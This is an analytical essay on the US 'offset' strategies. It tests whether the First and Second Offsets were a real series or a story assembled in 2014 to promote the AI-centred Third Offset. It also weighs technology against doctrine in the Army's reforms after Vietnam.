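# Were There a First and a Second Offset? Criticisms of the Offset Story and of Its Use for AI

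## The offset story as its advocates tell it

An offset strategy makes up for an adversary's advantage by moving the competition to an area where one is stronger, instead of matching the adversary's forces. The term became prominent in 2014, when leaders of the US Department of Defense began looking for a new offset strategy to regain a military edge over China and Russia. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, led the effort until 2017 and came to see artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines as its core.

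Work and other advocates call this initiative the Third Offset and present it as the successor to two Cold War successes. They use "First Offset" for President Dwight Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and "Second Offset" for the precision weapons, stealth aircraft, sensors and networks that the United States developed from the mid-1970s through the 1980s. Both names came into use after the events they describe.

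Stephen Welby, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for research and engineering, gave the Senate a fuller definition in 2016, which DeBiase (2017) adopts in *The 1970s and Early 1980s*, a study of the Army's part in the Second Offset. Welby said an offset strategy "seeks to asymmetrically compensate for a disadvantaged position". It uses new technologies and new operational concepts (ideas about how to fight a campaign) to shift the "axis of competition" toward one where the United States has a large advantage that it can keep. If the shift works, it lowers the value of what the adversary already owns and forces the adversary to spend money on a response. Building a better tank than the other side's would not qualify, because the contest would still be about tanks, but a cheap way of destroying tanks from far away might.

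### Nuclear weapons in place of divisions

The story starts with a shortage of American and allied soldiers. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation report by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), puts the Soviet Union's conventional (non-nuclear) ground forces in the early Cold War at nearly three times those of the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. In *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, a record of a forum in Washington (Work and Palomeros, 2015), Work counts in divisions, formations of some ten to twenty thousand soldiers each. He says Eisenhower estimated that it would take 92 American and allied divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones.

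Neither the United States nor its Western European allies wanted to pay for 92 divisions. Western Europe was still rebuilding, and its governments could not or would not contribute much more. Eisenhower believed that an American buildup on that scale would cripple the economy he was trying to protect, and he expected the competition with Moscow to last a long time.

Eisenhower's administration set out its answer in October 1953 in the document NSC 162/2, and called the policy the New Look. The United States would keep fewer troops and rely for deterrence on its ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" with nuclear weapons. These included strategic weapons for use against the Soviet Union and tactical weapons for use on the battlefield against an invading army. The United States then had a substantial lead in both the weapons and the means of delivering them. Work adds that the policy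 allowed Eisenhower to spend less on defense than earlier projected.

In the advocates' account, this advantage did not last. The Soviet Union built up its own nuclear forces while keeping its larger army, and by the 1970s the two countries were near parity. As the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained in *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014), the United States would now risk its own destruction if it answered an invasion of Western Europe by using nuclear weapons first, so its threat to do so was no longer credible.

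### Precision weapons in place of nuclear ones

Work told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that the Soviet Union spent heavily on conventional arms while the United States fought in Vietnam. By the mid-1970s, many in Washington believed that the Soviets had conventional superiority in Europe as well as nuclear parity.

The military problem was that Soviet plans called for an attack in successive waves, or echelons. The first would break into NATO's defenses, and the second and third would drive through any gap. Robert Tomes writes in *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, that a single NATO battalion at the front might have met as many as 120 tanks within thirty minutes. NATO had little ground to give up, so it needed to hit the later echelons while they were still on the road, far behind the front, and to do so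 without nuclear weapons. The October 1973 war made this need urgent, because Israel and its Arab neighbors together lost more armor and artillery than the US Army then had in Europe.

In the summer of 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began an 18-month study called the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP). Its purpose was to find better ways for the president to respond to an attack by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. People from industry led its panels. The study's main recommendation was to pursue conventional weapons with "near-zero miss". The reasoning was that a warhead that lands exactly on its target can be small, so a sufficiently accurate conventional weapon can do many of the jobs that planners had assumed required a nuclear one.

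*The Cold War Offset Strategy* (Tomes 2014) describes a subsequent plan to spend some forty percent of the Pentagon's research and development funds for fiscal year 1977, more than four billion dollars, on tactical problems such as precision strike, battlefield surveillance and anti-tank weapons. Harold Brown became secretary of defense in 1977, with William Perry in charge of research and engineering. Perry told Congress in 1978 that precision weapons would move the competition to a technological area where the United States had "a fundamental long-term advantage", and would strengthen deterrence "without having to compete tank for tank, missile for missile". Welby's definition, almost forty years later, is close to a paraphrase of this testimony.

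DARPA combined these technologies in a program called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would pick out vehicles moving far behind the enemy's front. A command post would turn the radar data into target locations and pass them directly to missile units and aircraft. A missile would then fly to the area and release submunitions, small warheads that attack individual tanks. Tests of the components began in 1979. In the full demonstration, which Tomes dates to late 1981 and Work to 1982, the system destroyed tanks ninety miles away.

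According to Work, Soviet officers had already run a war game in 1979 which suggested that such a network would break up an attack before any breakthrough, if it performed as the Americans expected. After the demonstration, they took the result seriously. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, declared that conventional weapons of this kind could achieve roughly the effect of tactical nuclear weapons.

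Much of the case for the Second Offset as a deterrent rests on this Soviet reaction. Gentile and colleagues point out that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can know whether either Cold War offset would have stopped it. But deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, so the Soviet chief of staff's high opinion of the new weapons is relevant evidence, though it doesn't show whether Moscow would otherwise have attacked. Advocates cite the quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 as evidence from combat.

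### The launch of the Third Offset

Work, a retired Marine artillery officer, became deputy secretary on May 1, 2014, after a year as head of CNAS. He had taken the word "offset", and the idea of a series of offsets, from a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped lead the development of stealth under Perry. That August, Work spoke to students starting the academic year at the National Defense University in Washington. He warned them that American forces might arrive in a future war and face weapons that reversed their technological advantage. According to the official text, the Department of Defense's *National Defense University Convocation*, he concluded that the country needed "a third offset strategy", which would require new operational concepts and ways of organizing as well as new technology.

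Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel made this official on November 15, 2014. In a memo to the department, he created the Defense Innovation Initiative and warned that American dominance "in key warfighting domains is eroding", as the Foreign Policy Association's *Hagel, Pentagon Say U.S. Falling Behind in Warfare Technology* quotes him. The same day, he told the Reagan National Defense Forum that he expected the initiative to develop into a third offset strategy. He revived the LRRDPP by name and put Work in charge of a panel of senior officials to drive the effort. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) lists robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing among the technologies he considered promising. In an article for Defense One (2014) shortly afterwards, he cited the New Look and the original LRRDPP as precedents.

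Pentagon planners worried that American forces could be kept out of distant wars. The United States usually fights far from home, and its promises to allies depend on getting ships, aircraft and troops across an ocean. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia had invested in accurate long-range missiles and in air defenses that could keep those forces away, a combination the planners call anti-access/area denial. China's air defenses could threaten aircraft hundreds of miles from its coast. Work took this to mean that both countries had acquired the tools of the Second Offset, guided weapons tied to networks of sensors, and had reached rough parity with the United States, at least near their own borders. Gentile and colleagues report this as the planners' perception and did not check it against intelligence assessments.

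From June to November 2014, Work looked for technologies that would turn parity back into an advantage. A study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, settled the question for him. In the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, a transcript from November 2015, he recalled that every member of the study believed AI and autonomy were at an "inflection point", though they could not prove it.

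Work's argument for AI starts from a war in which both sides have guided weapons. In older warfare most shots missed, so an attacker needed mass. A guided missile usually hits unless something stops it, so an attacker needs only to fire more missiles than the defender can intercept. Once both sides can shoot accurately, the advantage goes to whichever understands the battle and acts on it faster. Some threats are already too fast for people to handle, such as cyberattacks, electronic jamming and missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound. Work wanted machines that learn and respond to these by themselves.

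For most other decisions he wanted machines to advise people. He liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. He also wanted combat units that mix crewed and uncrewed vehicles, electronic aids for individual soldiers, and autonomous weapons that share information during an attack. In the interview with Manea he described AI in every part of a "battle network": the sensors, the command system, the weapons, and the supply and repair that support them. Humans would generally stay in control or supervise, with exceptions such as missile defense. But Gentile and colleagues found that some leaders of the Third Offset, and sometimes Work himself, did not mind which technologies the strategy used so long as they came with new ways of fighting.

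### Why advocates treat the three as one series

Work traces the habit of offsetting to before Eisenhower, to what he calls the "90-division gamble" of the Second World War. When the United States entered the war, he told Manea, planners concluded that victory would take more than 200 infantry divisions and about 280 air combat groups. An army of that size would have taken too many workers from the factories, so the country's leaders capped the infantry at 90 divisions, kept all 280 air groups, and counted on air power to make up the difference. The plan left little margin, and during the Battle of the Bulge in 1944 the Army ran out of infantry and rushed untrained men to the front.

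Work says that Eisenhower knew all about this gamble, and that as president he heard that deterring an invasion of Europe would again take about 90 divisions. Work calls the matching numbers a coincidence, and the argument depends only on Eisenhower's memory of the gamble. If he had already seen a smaller army win with the help of superior technology, the New Look was more than a budget measure, and the United States had a way of thinking about larger enemies that it could use again.

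In the advocates' account, the two offsets followed a similar pattern. An adversary held an advantage that would have been ruinously expensive or impractical to match weapon for weapon. The United States instead used a technology in which it led, nuclear weapons in the 1950s and microelectronics in the 1970s, to persuade the adversary that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Work hoped that AI would serve the same purpose against China and Russia.

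He also sees a technical link between the offsets. Unguided weapons mostly miss, which favors the larger force. An atomic explosion is so powerful that a miss hardly matters, and a guided weapon lands very close to its target. Both allowed a smaller force to face a larger one that still depended on mass. Rivals reacted to each success and ended the advantage. Soviet nuclear parity created the need for precision weapons, and Chinese and Russian precision weapons created the need for a third offset. On this account, the three offsets are successive moves in one competition, which is a stronger claim than that they resemble each other.

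Tomes defends the middle case, arguing that the effort of the 1970s was a real strategy with a single objective, which was to offset the Warsaw Pact's conventional superiority and so make NATO less dependent on nuclear weapons. Perry later wrote that five administrations had pursued it consistently. Tomes thinks it went largely unnoticed because people tell the history of Cold War defense policy through famous slogans, such as containment, massive retaliation and détente, and "offset strategy" was too plain a phrase to become one. His articles were part of a project that CNAS ran with the website War on the Rocks. The project's directors, FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), disclosed in *Press Note* that Work had been the think tank's chief executive. Tomes's argument supports the reality of one offset and does not depend on there having been a first.

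None of these advocates attributes the earlier successes to technology alone. Hagel told the forum in 2014 that the critical innovation had been combining new systems with new operational concepts, and Welby told the Senate that neither Cold War offset was solely about technology. Work also acknowledged limits to the comparison with the Cold War. The United States now faced several rivals at once, and companies, not military laboratories, were driving the technologies he cared about most, which made them available to everyone. He expected competitors to follow quickly and did not think AI would bring another forty-year advantage.

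## The case that the series was put together afterwards

Critics often object that the Pentagon's leaders invented the offset lineage in 2014. The objection combines three claims: that nobody in the 1950s or 1970s used the word "offset" for these policies, that nobody then numbered them as a series, and, most seriously, that the policies had no common aim or plan. Each claim needs its own evidence, because officials can carry out a plan without naming it, and a name can be older than the numbering.

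The main text for the 1950s is NSC 162/2, a statement that the National Security Council (1953) adopted. Gentile and colleagues quote three later texts: Perry's 1978 testimony, the annual report that Harold Brown issued in January 1981 as he left office, and "Desert Storm and Deterrence", which Perry published in Foreign Affairs in 1991. Perry (1997) returned to the subject in *Perry on Precision Strike*, at the end of his own term as secretary of defense. Tomes (2004) wrote a doctoral dissertation on the period, *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, and published a book on it in 2007. Hagel (2014) described the new initiative to defense companies in Rhode Island in September 2014, in *"Defense Innovation Days" Opening Keynote*. His November speech to the Reagan forum appeared as *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (2014).

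| Date | Who | What they called the policy | Numbered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1953 | National Security Council, NSC 162/2 | No use of "offset" for the policy | No |
| 1978 | William Perry, testimony to Congress | A "shift" of the competition to an area of American advantage | No |
| January 1981 | Harold Brown, annual report for fiscal 1982 | Technology can "help offset numerical advantages of an adversary" | No |
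| 1991 | William Perry, "Desert Storm and Deterrence" | The offset strategy, in the singular | No |
| January 1997 | Perry, speech | "The offset strategy", since replaced by "force dominance" | No |
| 2004 and 2007 | Tomes, dissertation and book | "The Offset Strategy", meaning the effort of the 1970s and 1980s | No |
| January 2014 | Paul Kaminski, talk on stealth | One "offset strategy", used on two occasions | No |
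| August 2014 | Robert Work, National Defense University | "A third offset strategy" | Yes |
| September 2014 | Hagel, Rhode Island | "First the New Look", then the LRRDPP, then a "third" strategy | Yes |
| November 2014 | Hagel, Reagan forum | A "third 'offset' strategy" | Yes |

### The word

The critics are right that Eisenhower's NSC 162/2 does not use "offset" in its later sense. The Council used the word once, when it considered whether new revenue could make up for a tax cut. It came closest to the later meaning when it wrote that only the United States could maintain the atomic capability to "counterbalance Soviet atomic power", but that refers to balancing Soviet atomic weapons, not Soviet divisions. Still, the document does contain the idea of using atomic weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. The Council judged that Western forces in Europe could not stop a full-scale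 Soviet attack from overrunning the region, and it considered American readiness to answer with atomic weapons the major deterrent.

The claim fails for the effort of the 1970s. Brown used the verb "offset" in an official report 33 years before Work took up the term. He went on to call superior technology an alternative to "matching an adversary tank-for-tank or soldier-for-soldier", a phrase that Hagel repeated, in quotation marks, at the Reagan forum. By 1991 the effort had a name. In 1997 Perry said, "Today, we don't call it the offset strategy", because he thought the name no longer fitted. In the 1970s technology had to make up for a three-to-one disadvantage in tanks and artillery. In 1997 the Pentagon expected to fight countries such as Iraq or North Korea with about equal numbers, so the same technology would let it dominate.

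A narrower version of the claim still holds. Officials of the Carter years had the idea and used the verb "offset", but it isn't clear that they also had the name "offset strategy". Brown was writing about technology in general, and "offset" in his sentence is an ordinary verb. The name first appears in this record in 1991, in an article Perry wrote when he was out of government, after a victory that seemed to justify programs he had once run. Gentile and colleagues write that a few people, including Brown, had already called the effort an offset, without capital letters, but they cite the 1991 article for this.

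### The numbering

In a talk about stealth aircraft, posted on YouTube on January 22, 2014, Kaminski described an offset strategy that the United States had used twice, in the early 1950s and again from the mid-1970s to the end of the 1980s. This made a series possible, though he did not call the two uses the first and second offsets. Earlier writers had usually treated them separately. In the table of contents of his dissertation, for example, Tomes lists the New Look under nuclear strategy and the "Offset Strategy" in a later chapter, next to the Army's doctrine and the 1973 war.

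Work told the RAND team that he watched the video, discussed it with Kaminski, and found in it the narrative "hook" for ideas he already had. He also met Perry and Andrew Marshall, the longtime head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. By August he was speaking publicly about a third offset, and in September Hagel named the two that came before it. *The Third Offset Strategy* (Kantz, 2016), a master's thesis by an Air Force major, notes that people rarely if ever spoke of a "First Offset Strategy" before Hagel's launch, and that they knew the later effort simply as "the Offset Strategy". Kantz makes this claim in a footnote without surveying earlier usage, but the chronological record supports it.

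People soon applied the numbers to earlier strategies. The U.S. Department of War's *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*, a Pentagon speech for the 25th anniversary of the 1991 war against Iraq, referred to "what Bill Perry and Paul Kaminski refer to as the 2nd Offset Strategy". Both men may have adopted the number by then, but neither had used it in the earlier statements listed above.

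Gentile and colleagues call the terms First and Second Offset "ahistorical". They add that the accuracy of Work's narrative "is beside the point", because he used it to change how the Pentagon thought. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former deputy head of US intelligence, told them that Work wanted to give people "permission to think outside the lines", and that the "myth" of the two earlier offsets helped him do it. The RAND team compares this to the stories that military units tell about their own past to build cohesion. Work later thought he might have met less resistance if he had kept the plainer name, Defense Innovation Initiative, instead of the offset label.

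This is a reasonable defense of using the story to lead an institution, but a poor one of using it as evidence, which Hagel also did. He told the Reagan forum, "We've accomplished this before", then credited Brown and Perry with establishing the original LRRDPP. That study began in 1973, and they took office in 1977. The mistake is small, but it credits one Pentagon team with the work of several.

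The Navalist's *Upsetting the Third Offset*, an essay from the end of Work's time in office in 2017, compares the label to "the Renaissance". Leonardo, Michelangelo and Machiavelli did not know they were living in one, because nineteenth-century historians came up with the term. The essay says that Eisenhower, Brown and Perry likewise did not know they were creating offsets, and that they were trying to deal with an enemy whose forces were superior at the time.

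The comparison with the Renaissance suits Eisenhower better than Perry, who called his own policy an offset strategy. It also helps defenders of the series, because historians still use "Renaissance" for people and works that they think have something important in common. A name invented later does no harm if it describes a real pattern, so critics have to argue that the grouping itself is wrong or hides too much.

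### What the numbered story leaves out

Advocates assembled the series to recommend another offset, so they had a reason to emphasize what had gone well. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist then at CNAS, described the political drawbacks of the New Look in *Superiority at any Price?* (2014), two weeks before Hagel's speech at the Reagan forum. He wanted a third offset but thought the Pentagon should be honest about what had failed.

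Jackson's central point is that American planners knew their nuclear lead was a "wasting asset", which would lose value as other countries built bombs, so some officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union or China before the lead disappeared. The Soviets expected any direct war to bring massive retaliation, which gave them a reason to strike first. He also argues that American nuclear threats pushed China, and eventually North Korea, to seek nuclear weapons.

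The policy also worked badly in smaller crises, because few people could believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a limited stake. Jackson writes that massive retaliation did not deter China in the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and that China ended up occupying the Dachen islands, which Taiwan also claimed. Eisenhower's commitment to a nuclear strategy left him with few other ways to respond.

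NSC 162/2 supports much of this. The National Security Council predicted that when both sides had plenty of atomic weapons they might reach a stalemate, and that the threat of general war would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". The administration therefore recognized the weakness when it adopted the policy. In January 1955 the chief of naval operations, Admiral Robert Carney, told the Council that it would be "unsound" to shape all American forces around a single idea of war.

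Jackson's argument about the arms race needs more qualification. The Council estimated that the Soviet Union in 1953 already had enough bombs and aircraft to do serious damage to the United States, so its arsenal was growing before the New Look began. Jackson also grants that the policy did what Eisenhower wanted. He objects to its harmful effects, and this objection does not count against the resemblance between the two offsets.

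Andy Massie, a Royal Air Force pilot on exchange at US Air Force headquarters, objects to treating the Cold War as a contest between conventional forces. In *Reframing the Third Offset as a 21st-Century Model for Deterrence*, published in War on the Rocks, he points out that the precision weapons of the 1970s and 1980s operated under a nuclear umbrella. Neither side could win a decisive conventional victory without risking nuclear retaliation, so it is hard to say how much of the deterrence came from the new weapons. He believes the real American advantage over the Soviet Union was its network of alliances and a global system of trade.

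The argument about alliances also applies to the New Look. The Council wrote that the United States could not meet its defense needs "even at exorbitant cost" without allies. Its bombers needed foreign bases to reach their targets, and its allies would have to supply most of the ground troops for local wars. Massie does not show that alliances mattered more than technology, and the two would be hard to separate, since the bombers depended on the bases. But an account of the New Look that mentions only nuclear weapons leaves out the alliances, which the Council considered essential.

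### Whether there was a common aim or plan

Both Cold War policies used a technological lead to avoid matching a larger Soviet army. This similarity appears in documents from the time and does not depend on the later labels "first" and "second". But the policies had different aims regarding money and nuclear weapons.

The Navalist describes the New Look as "defense on the cheap" more than an attempt to keep a technological lead. NSC 162/2 supports this reading well. The Council began by naming two basic problems, which were to meet the Soviet threat and to avoid seriously weakening the American economy in doing so. It recorded a federal deficit of $9.4 billion for fiscal year 1953, projected another of $3.8 billion for 1954, and noted that tax cuts worth $5 billion a year would take effect in January. It wanted adequate forces "at the lowest feasible cost". According to the State Department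 record of the meeting where Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security aide, briefed the Council on the draft, he listed the internal threat to the economy alongside massive retaliation among the draft's main points.

None of this proves that saving money was the only purpose, and the Council also insisted that the country must pay for whatever its security required. The budget motive and the offset are parts of the same argument, because nuclear weapons saved money by replacing divisions. But the motive does weaken the picture of Eisenhower as a leader looking for a new technology. Kantz observes that the New Look relied on a young technology that the country already had, and made it one part of a wider strategy.

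Military budgets rose during the later effort. Gentile and colleagues report that spending, adjusted for inflation, rose about six percent between 1977 and 1980, from $216.4 billion to $229.4 billion, and then grew by more than 40 percent by 1986. The Navalist complains that Ronald Reagan "gets no credit for an offset", although his buildup did more than any weapon to convince Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. The essay also concedes that the buildup centered on the new technologies, so the two explanations overlap. Marshall had connected them as early as 1972, when he proposed using American modernization to "induce Soviet costs to rise". This aim differed from making up for a shortage of tanks, although the same weapons could serve both.

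Eisenhower increased the country's reliance on nuclear weapons, while the planners of the 1970s wanted to reduce it. Between them, President John F. Kennedy argued that Eisenhower's New Look gave a president too few options short of nuclear war. He replaced it with Flexible Response, a policy of preparing for wars at every level. Flexible Response was still NATO's declared strategy in the 1970s, and Tomes, in his 2014 article for War on the Rocks, presents the new conventional weapons as the way to restore deterrence under it. The "Second Offset" therefore supported a policy that Kennedy had adopted to replace the "First". Work can still argue that the declining value of the first created a need for the second, but later officials could respond to that problem without following Eisenhower's example.

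The case for a common plan is much better for the 1970s and 1980s. The main testimony is Perry's claim that five administrations pursued the offset strategy consistently, though the count is a little puzzling. In 2016 Air & Space Forces Magazine named four presidents: Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan. The fifth administration would have to be Reagan's second term or that of George H. W. Bush. More important, Pentagon officials of both parties explained the effort to Congress in similar terms while it was happening. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's research chief from 1973, directed DARPA to work on the Soviet conventional threat and later presented the plan for fiscal year 1977, under Ford. Perry and Brown defended the same approach under Carter. This is enough to reject the claim that there was no common aim, at least from 1973 to 1981.

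Sharing an aim is not the same as having a plan, however, and accounts differ on where the strategy began. Tomes starts with Currie, and Hagel with Brown and Perry. Brown himself traced some of its deepest roots to the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Tomes also writes that the strategy "jelled" as an overall vision only in the late 1970s, when many of the programs were already under way, and that Perry saw how existing research could fit together. Greg Grant, an aide to Work, told the RAND team something similar. He said that Perry could not order the Air Force to put guided weapons ahead of everything else, so he started small and improved the technology until the services were persuaded. If so, the programs shaped the strategy as well as following from it.

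Archives could settle more of this. Useful evidence would include Currie's instructions to DARPA, the papers that each administration's officials left for their successors, and budget decisions that protected the radars, missiles and stealth aircraft as a group when money was short. If these records showed that each program won approval for its own reasons, and that officials linked them only when testifying to Congress, the critics would have a much stronger case. Showing that the plan reached back to Eisenhower would require different evidence, such as a memo in which Currie, Brown or Perry used the New Look as a model. So far, advocates have offered only a resemblance and a story about how each advantage wore out.

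The historian Edward Keefer has done part of this work in *Harold Brown: Offsetting the Soviet Military Challenge, 1977–1981*, an 840-page volume from the Pentagon's history office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017) reports that Keefer had access to classified records, and quotes the Pentagon's chief historian calling the book "an authorized history, but not an official one", meaning that the judgments are Keefer's own. Keefer concludes that Brown and his staff worked to offset the Soviet challenge, and that the Carter administration laid a foundation, ignored by historians, for Reagan's buildup. His account supports the case for continuity across a change of party.

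But the book covers four years under one secretary, so it cannot establish what Currie intended in 1973 or connect Brown to Eisenhower. Keefer also published it three years after Work and Hagel had made the term popular, so the word "offsetting" in its title is weak evidence of how people talked in the 1970s. Brown's report of January 1981 is the better source.

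## Technology or doctrine: what changed the US military after Vietnam

Even if the effort of the 1970s was a real strategy, its weapons may not deserve most of the credit for what followed. Technological determinism is the view that new technology by itself decides how wars are fought and won, and that doctrine (an armed force's official statement of how it intends to fight) and organization follow from it. Critics find this view in the offset story, which presents nuclear weapons, precision weapons and AI in turn as the source of an American advantage. Gentile and colleagues write that the Third Offset drew skepticism because it looked like faith in a technological "silver bullet". It reminded people of the "revolution in military affairs", the popular 1990s idea that information technology and precision weapons had transformed warfare.

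Historians can test the charge in two ways. If doctrine followed from technology, the new weapons should predate the new doctrine. If technology was enough by itself, an army with the new weapons but unchanged training and doctrine should have done about as well.

### How the Army rebuilt itself

The rival account starts with an army in very poor condition. To fight in Vietnam without calling up the reserves, the Army grew from 973,000 soldiers in early 1965 to 1.57 million in mid-1968, and it took people and equipment from its units elsewhere. *An Army Transformed* (Nielsen, 2010) reports that annual turnover reached 80 percent in units in Europe and 120 percent in units in the United States, so officers could hardly build cohesive units. *Deciding What Has to Be Done* (Herbert, 1988) judges that the Seventh Army, which would have had to meet a Soviet attack on West Germany, was probably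 less ready for war than at any time in its history.

The Army's first reforms concerned people. President Richard Nixon had promised to end the draft, and from 1973 the Army had to attract volunteers. General William Westmoreland, chief of staff from 1968 to 1972, set up a system of schools for sergeants, who do most of the daily work of teaching and leading young soldiers. Nielsen considers the schools Westmoreland's most important reform. Westmoreland's successor, General Creighton Abrams, persuaded the secretary of defense to hold the Army at about 785,000 soldiers after years of cuts. Abrams also concentrated scarce development money on five weapons, later known as the Big Five: the M1 tank, the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, the Apache and Blackhawk helicopters, and the Patriot air defense missile.

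On July 1, 1973, the Army opened its Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which put doctrine, training and the development of equipment under one four-star general. Previously, one headquarters had run the schools and commanded all the units in the United States, while another worked on future equipment and organization. *U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command, 1973-1982* (Nielsen 2003) argues that combining these responsibilities let TRADOC's commanders coordinate the reforms, so that soldiers trained for the Army's written doctrine with the weapons it was buying.

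Three months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Casualties in armored units reached 50 percent, and Abrams asked TRADOC's first commander, General William DePuy, what the war meant for the US Army. In January 1974 DePuy replied that the lessons concerned tactics, organization and training as well as which weapons to buy. The historian Saul Bronfeld, whose work DeBiase summarizes, thinks the war mainly confirmed what Abrams and DePuy already believed. It also gave them a strong argument for funding the Big Five.

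DePuy put his conclusions into a new edition of the Army's main field manual, FM 100-5, dated July 1, 1976. Its doctrine, which became known as Active Defense, called for commanders to find the enemy's main effort, move forces from quieter parts of the line to meet it, and wear it down from one defensive position after another. They had little room to retreat, and they had to win the first battle because NATO's reserves could not match the Soviet Union's.

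DePuy's manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 100–5* (1976), gives determinists some support because its chapter "Modern Weapons on the Modern Battlefield" comes before "How to Fight". But the weapons already existed, and Arab and Israeli forces had recently used similar ones against each other. Gentile and colleagues note that Active Defense relied on the technology of the 1960s and early 1970s, when precision weapons were still at an early stage.

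TRADOC also changed how units trained. A new evaluation program tested whether they could carry out the manual's doctrine, which gave commanders a reason to practice it. The Army then built combat training centers where whole units fought mock battles against a skilled opposing force. After the 1991 war with Iraq, the Pentagon told Congress that some people called the armored training at Fort Irwin, California, "tougher than anything the troops ran into in Iraq".

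### AirLand Battle and the Soviet echelons

Many officers disliked Active Defense. According to the U.S. Army's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle*, critics ridiculed it as contrary to the Army's main historical strength, the offense. The National Interest's *AirLand Battle* explains their complaint that a force that shifts to meet each attack lets the enemy choose where the central fight takes place. A defender who wins the first battle this way also still has to face the enemy's next echelon.

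General Donn Starry, who took over TRADOC in 1977, concentrated on those later echelons. A Center for Naval Analyses study of his reforms lists the predictable use of echelons among the Soviet army's weaknesses, along with tactical rigidity and inferior technology. An army that attacks in waves doesn't have all its strength at the front at once, and its second wave can be attacked before it arrives.

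AirLand Battle, which the Army published in 1982 and revised in 1986, therefore called for two fights at the same time. At the front, ground forces would stop or slow the first echelon. Far behind it, aircraft and long-range weapons would hit the second echelon, its supplies and its command posts. Even if these deep attacks only delayed the second echelon, the first would fight for a time without reinforcement, and American commanders could use that time to counterattack its flanks. An outnumbered army might then have the advantage at a particular place for several hours.

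AirLand Battle depended on cooperation between the Army and the Air Force, because a ground commander's counterattack would fail if aircraft struck the wrong column or struck too late. In the 1970s, the Army was responsible for the close fight and the Air Force for the deep one, according to ALSSA, a center that writes procedures for joint operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the two services had eventually agreed on a concept they called "Joint Attack of the Second Echelon".

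The RAND history confuses Active Defense with AirLand Battle. Gentile and colleagues write that Active Defense emphasized striking deep behind the Soviet front to destroy the staging on which the second echelon depended. They give no source for this. They cite John Romjue's 1984 Army history, *From Active Defense to AirLand Battle*, for their next point, about NATO's need to win the first battle, but Romjue presents the deep attack as an idea that Starry developed after the 1976 manual. The U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges* also says that the 1982 and 1986 editions of the manual introduced attacks throughout the depth of the battlefield to correct weaknesses in the earlier one. The error matters because it moves the deep attack back to 1976, before Perry took office and before anyone had tested the weapons for it.

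There was some continuity between DePuy's doctrine and Starry's, which may explain the confusion. Herbert describes how DePuy's staff worked with the Air Force's Tactical Air Command on an "air-land battle" in the mid-1970s. Kaufman's *Continuity and Evolution* disputes the usual story that the Army simply rejected Active Defense once DePuy retired. Starry had worked closely with DePuy and agreed with him on most questions. Nielsen thinks they differed most in how they wrote doctrine, since DePuy wrote parts of the manual himself, while Starry delegated more because he expected officers to accept a doctrine that more of them had helped write.

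### Which came first

The dates do not support a simple story in either direction.

| Date | Doctrine | Training and personnel | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1972 | — | Westmoreland creates the schools for sergeants | War in Vietnam delays new equipment |
| 1972–1974 | DePuy studies the October 1973 war | Draft calls end; TRADOC opens July 1, 1973 | Abrams chooses the Big Five; DARPA begins the LRRDPP |
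| 1976 | Active Defense, July 1 | TRADOC ties unit tests to doctrine | Big Five in development |
| 1977–1981 | Starry's staff revises the doctrine | Army develops combat training centers | Perry directs Pentagon research; the F-117 stealth aircraft first flies in 1981 |
| 1982 | AirLand Battle | — | Assault Breaker has just shown that deep attack is feasible |
| 1986 | AirLand Battle, revised | — | Large purchases of the Big Five continue |

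The Army had created TRADOC, reformed the education of its sergeants and chosen its five main weapons before Harold Brown and Perry arrived in 1977. Presidents Jimmy Carter and Reagan paid for weapons that Abrams had already selected, though Gentile and colleagues connect the M1 and the Bradley with a modernization program that began under Carter. The M1 also fits poorly with Welby's definition of an offset, because it was a better tank for fighting other tanks.

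Defenders of doctrine can exaggerate too. As recently as 2025, some claimed that AirLand Battle's requirements produced the F-117 and the M1. Both programs were under way before the 1982 manual, and the M1 was under way before Starry began to revise the previous manual. Stealth came from research that DARPA encouraged, not from an Army request for help against the second echelon.

Herbert's account of the 1976 manual suggests a better explanation, which is that the Army's weapons limited what DePuy could write, and he wrote partly to protect those weapons. Herbert calls the manual "at once a fighting doctrine and a procurement strategy", because DePuy hoped it would give the Army convincing arguments for keeping its new weapons. He adds that armies spend so long developing weapons that they can rarely adopt a doctrine their existing equipment doesn't suit. The Army still needed thirteen years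 and three manuals to get the doctrine "right enough", according to *Lessons from the Past*, a paper from the Association of the United States Army.

DeBiase reaches a similar conclusion about the Army. He finds that its leaders had recognized the need for both new concepts and new technology before Brown and Perry began their effort, and that the concepts mattered as much as the technology. His evidence is limited because he used mostly secondary works, did no archival research or interviews, and compared six authors by noting which topics each discussed. This is enough to show that doctrine contributed, but not how much. He also assumes that the victory of 1991 proved the reforms effective, which is disputed.

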